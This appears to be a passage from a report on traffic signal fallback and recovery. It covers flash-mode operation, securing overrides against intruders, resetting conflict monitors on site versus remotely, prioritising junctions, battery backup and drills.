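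Signals that fall back to flashing can show yellow on the main road and red on the side road. This keeps main-road traffic moving, but side-road drivers have to find gaps in it. The Texas transport department's *Flashing Operation* recommends flashing red in every direction after a malfunction, which slows traffic but gives side-road drivers a turn.

Returning a signal from flashing to normal operation is risky because drivers have been treating it as a stop or yield sign. Under California's rules, the normal cycle starts with a green light for the main road. If the signal was flashing red in every direction, the rules recommend at least 6 seconds of steady red first.

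Toronto Transportation's *Maintenance Recommendation for Conflict Flash Reset Procedure* (2012) relies more on the technician. Before resetting anything, the technician confirms the fault with the dispatcher and writes down the monitor's fault messages, its active channels and what the controller was doing. After the repair, the technician records the voltages, resets the monitor and sets the controller to the main road's yellow. When traffic allows, the technician ends flash mode, moves the signals to all-red five seconds later, and lets them run automatically once vehicles and pedestrians have stopped. Records like these would have helped to settle what happened in Denver.

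Toronto's signal cabinets have a separate police compartment with switches for flash mode and manual control. A city that gives officers this access should let them decide when a green ends but leave the timing of the yellow and all-red intervals to the controller, so that a tired officer can't cut a yellow short.

### Securing the override

An intruder could use any override that staff can use. The safest override is a switch in the cabinet that works without the network, because an intruder would have to visit each junction to use it. The Federal Transit Administration applies the same principle when it recommends a physical switch to block remote changes to industrial controllers.

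Some control rooms may not need remote command. In the simplest arrangement in South African guidance from SARTSMA, the central computer only monitors the street equipment. A city with few incidents could work this way and send technicians to make changes, though it would respond more slowly to a crash or an evacuation.

Each person with remote command needs their own account, protected by a password and a second proof of identity. The city should close an account as soon as its user leaves or loses the right to use it. It should also test that closing an account works, because Los Angeles tried to block its engineers' access before the 2006 strike and failed. The AI needs its own account that can only request a phase, and cannot upload plans, change the clock or switch off a check.

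A limit on how many junctions one person can change in a given period would slow down intruders and the spread of mistakes. If an account could change only five junctions every ten minutes, an intruder with one stolen password would need 10 hours to reach 300 junctions, which would give staff time to notice. A second person could approve larger changes in an emergency.

Switching to an approved stored plan should be an exception. One operator should be able to do this for the whole city at once, as Łódź did after its server failures, because the worst likely result is delay. This is safe only if the plans are trustworthy, so uploading a new plan should require two people, and the roadside controller should still check the plan's minimum greens and clearance times.

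Logs should record who gave each command, when, and what the lamps showed afterward. The control room should send copies to a computer that its own staff cannot edit, since the Los Angeles engineers were staff themselves. Toronto keeps a paper logbook in the cabinet, which nobody can alter over a network.

Emergency priority is also an override, and any vehicle with a transmitter can trigger it. The Dutch radio system accepted false requests, so a junction should limit the harm each one can do. A fire engine at 50 km/h covers 300 metres in about 22 seconds, so a green that ends after a minute would be long enough for most approaches, though a city would have to allow longer for a convoy. The junction should keep the full clearance interval and report repeated requests to the control room, where staff can compare them with the locations of real emergency vehicles.

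### Resetting on site or remotely

To illustrate the cost of resetting every monitor at its cabinet, suppose an attack puts 300 junctions into flash mode and a city has 10 crews that need 30 minutes for each one:

300 × 0.5 hours / 10 crews = 15 hours

The crews would also need rest, so the work would run into a second day. If the monitors accepted remote resets, three operators could restore all 300 junctions in 3 hours and 20 minutes, assuming each operator took two minutes per junction to check a camera and do the reset.

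After an ordinary fault, a remote reset carries a small risk that drivers will briefly see conflicting greens again if the cause is still there. The larger risk is that an intruder could use the reset. At one reset every 10 seconds, drivers would face 360 short conflicts an hour. The intruder who caused the outage may still be in the network when the city starts to recover, which is when the city would most want to use remote resets.

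On-site reset is therefore the better choice, and a city can shorten the 15 hours in other ways. If it trained electricians from other departments to make up 30 teams, they would finish in 5 hours. Controllers that reject forbidden requests would prevent many of the visits, because the junction would move to its stored plan before the monitor had to trip. Staff should also disconnect the control network before the crews set out, so that an intruder can't undo their work.

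A city that finds even 5 hours too long could ask manufacturers for a monitor that accepts one remote reset between visits and keeps the count in its own memory. An intruder could use up that reset but could not cause hundreds of conflicts. However, the monitor would need a network connection, which could have its own flaws.

### Which junctions to restore first

Repairing the busiest junctions first can save drivers as much time as adding crews. Suppose 30 of the 300 junctions are busy and each causes 100 hours of driver delay for every hour it flashes, while the other 270 cause 10 hours each. If 10 crews repair the junctions in random order, the total delay is about 44,000 hours. If they start with the busy junctions, it falls 41%, to about 26,000 hours. This calculation assumes constant traffic, so the real saving would depend on the time of day.

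The list should rank junctions by safety as well as delay. Even a quiet junction beside a railway crossing belongs near the top, because signals in flash mode can't give vehicles queued on the tracks a green light to move off. Wide crossings near schools and hospitals also deserve priority, since pedestrians lose their Walk signal while the junction flashes. Officers can go to the busiest places on the list and direct traffic until a crew arrives. The city needs to write the list in advance and print it, in case the computers that hold it are also down.

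### Batteries

A battery keeps a junction working through a power cut, and it lasts longer if the junction switches from AI control to its stored plan. Suppose the lamps use 150 watts, the controller and monitor 50, and the AI computer and cameras 100. A 1,200 watt-hour battery would run everything for 4 hours, or 6 hours if the AI computer and cameras were switched off and the junction ran its stored plan.

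Flash mode uses even less power because the lamps are lit for only half to two-thirds of the time, so the same battery would last at least 8 hours. At a busy junction, it makes sense to run the stored plan first and save some charge for flash mode. A reserve of 200 watt-hours would provide at least 80 minutes of flashing, which gives an officer time to arrive before the signals go dark.

### Drills

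A fallback that nobody has tested may not work, and Łódź discovered the problem with its fallback during morning traffic. A technician can test the fallbacks during the yearly conflict monitor test. With 300 junctions, that means about six visits a week.

At a quiet hour, the technician can unplug the AI, disconnect a detector and cut the network link in turn, timing how long the junction takes to change mode after each. On the same visit, the technician should check that the stored plan suits current traffic, the police switch works and the battery carries the load. Staff should also load the controller's backup settings onto a spare unit, because an untested backup file may be incomplete.

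The control room needs separate practice with many junctions failing at once. In one exercise, operators could work without their screens, directing crews and police by phone from the printed list. The city would learn how many crews and officers can turn out on a weekday evening, and could replace the 10 crews and 30 minutes in the calculation above with its own figures.
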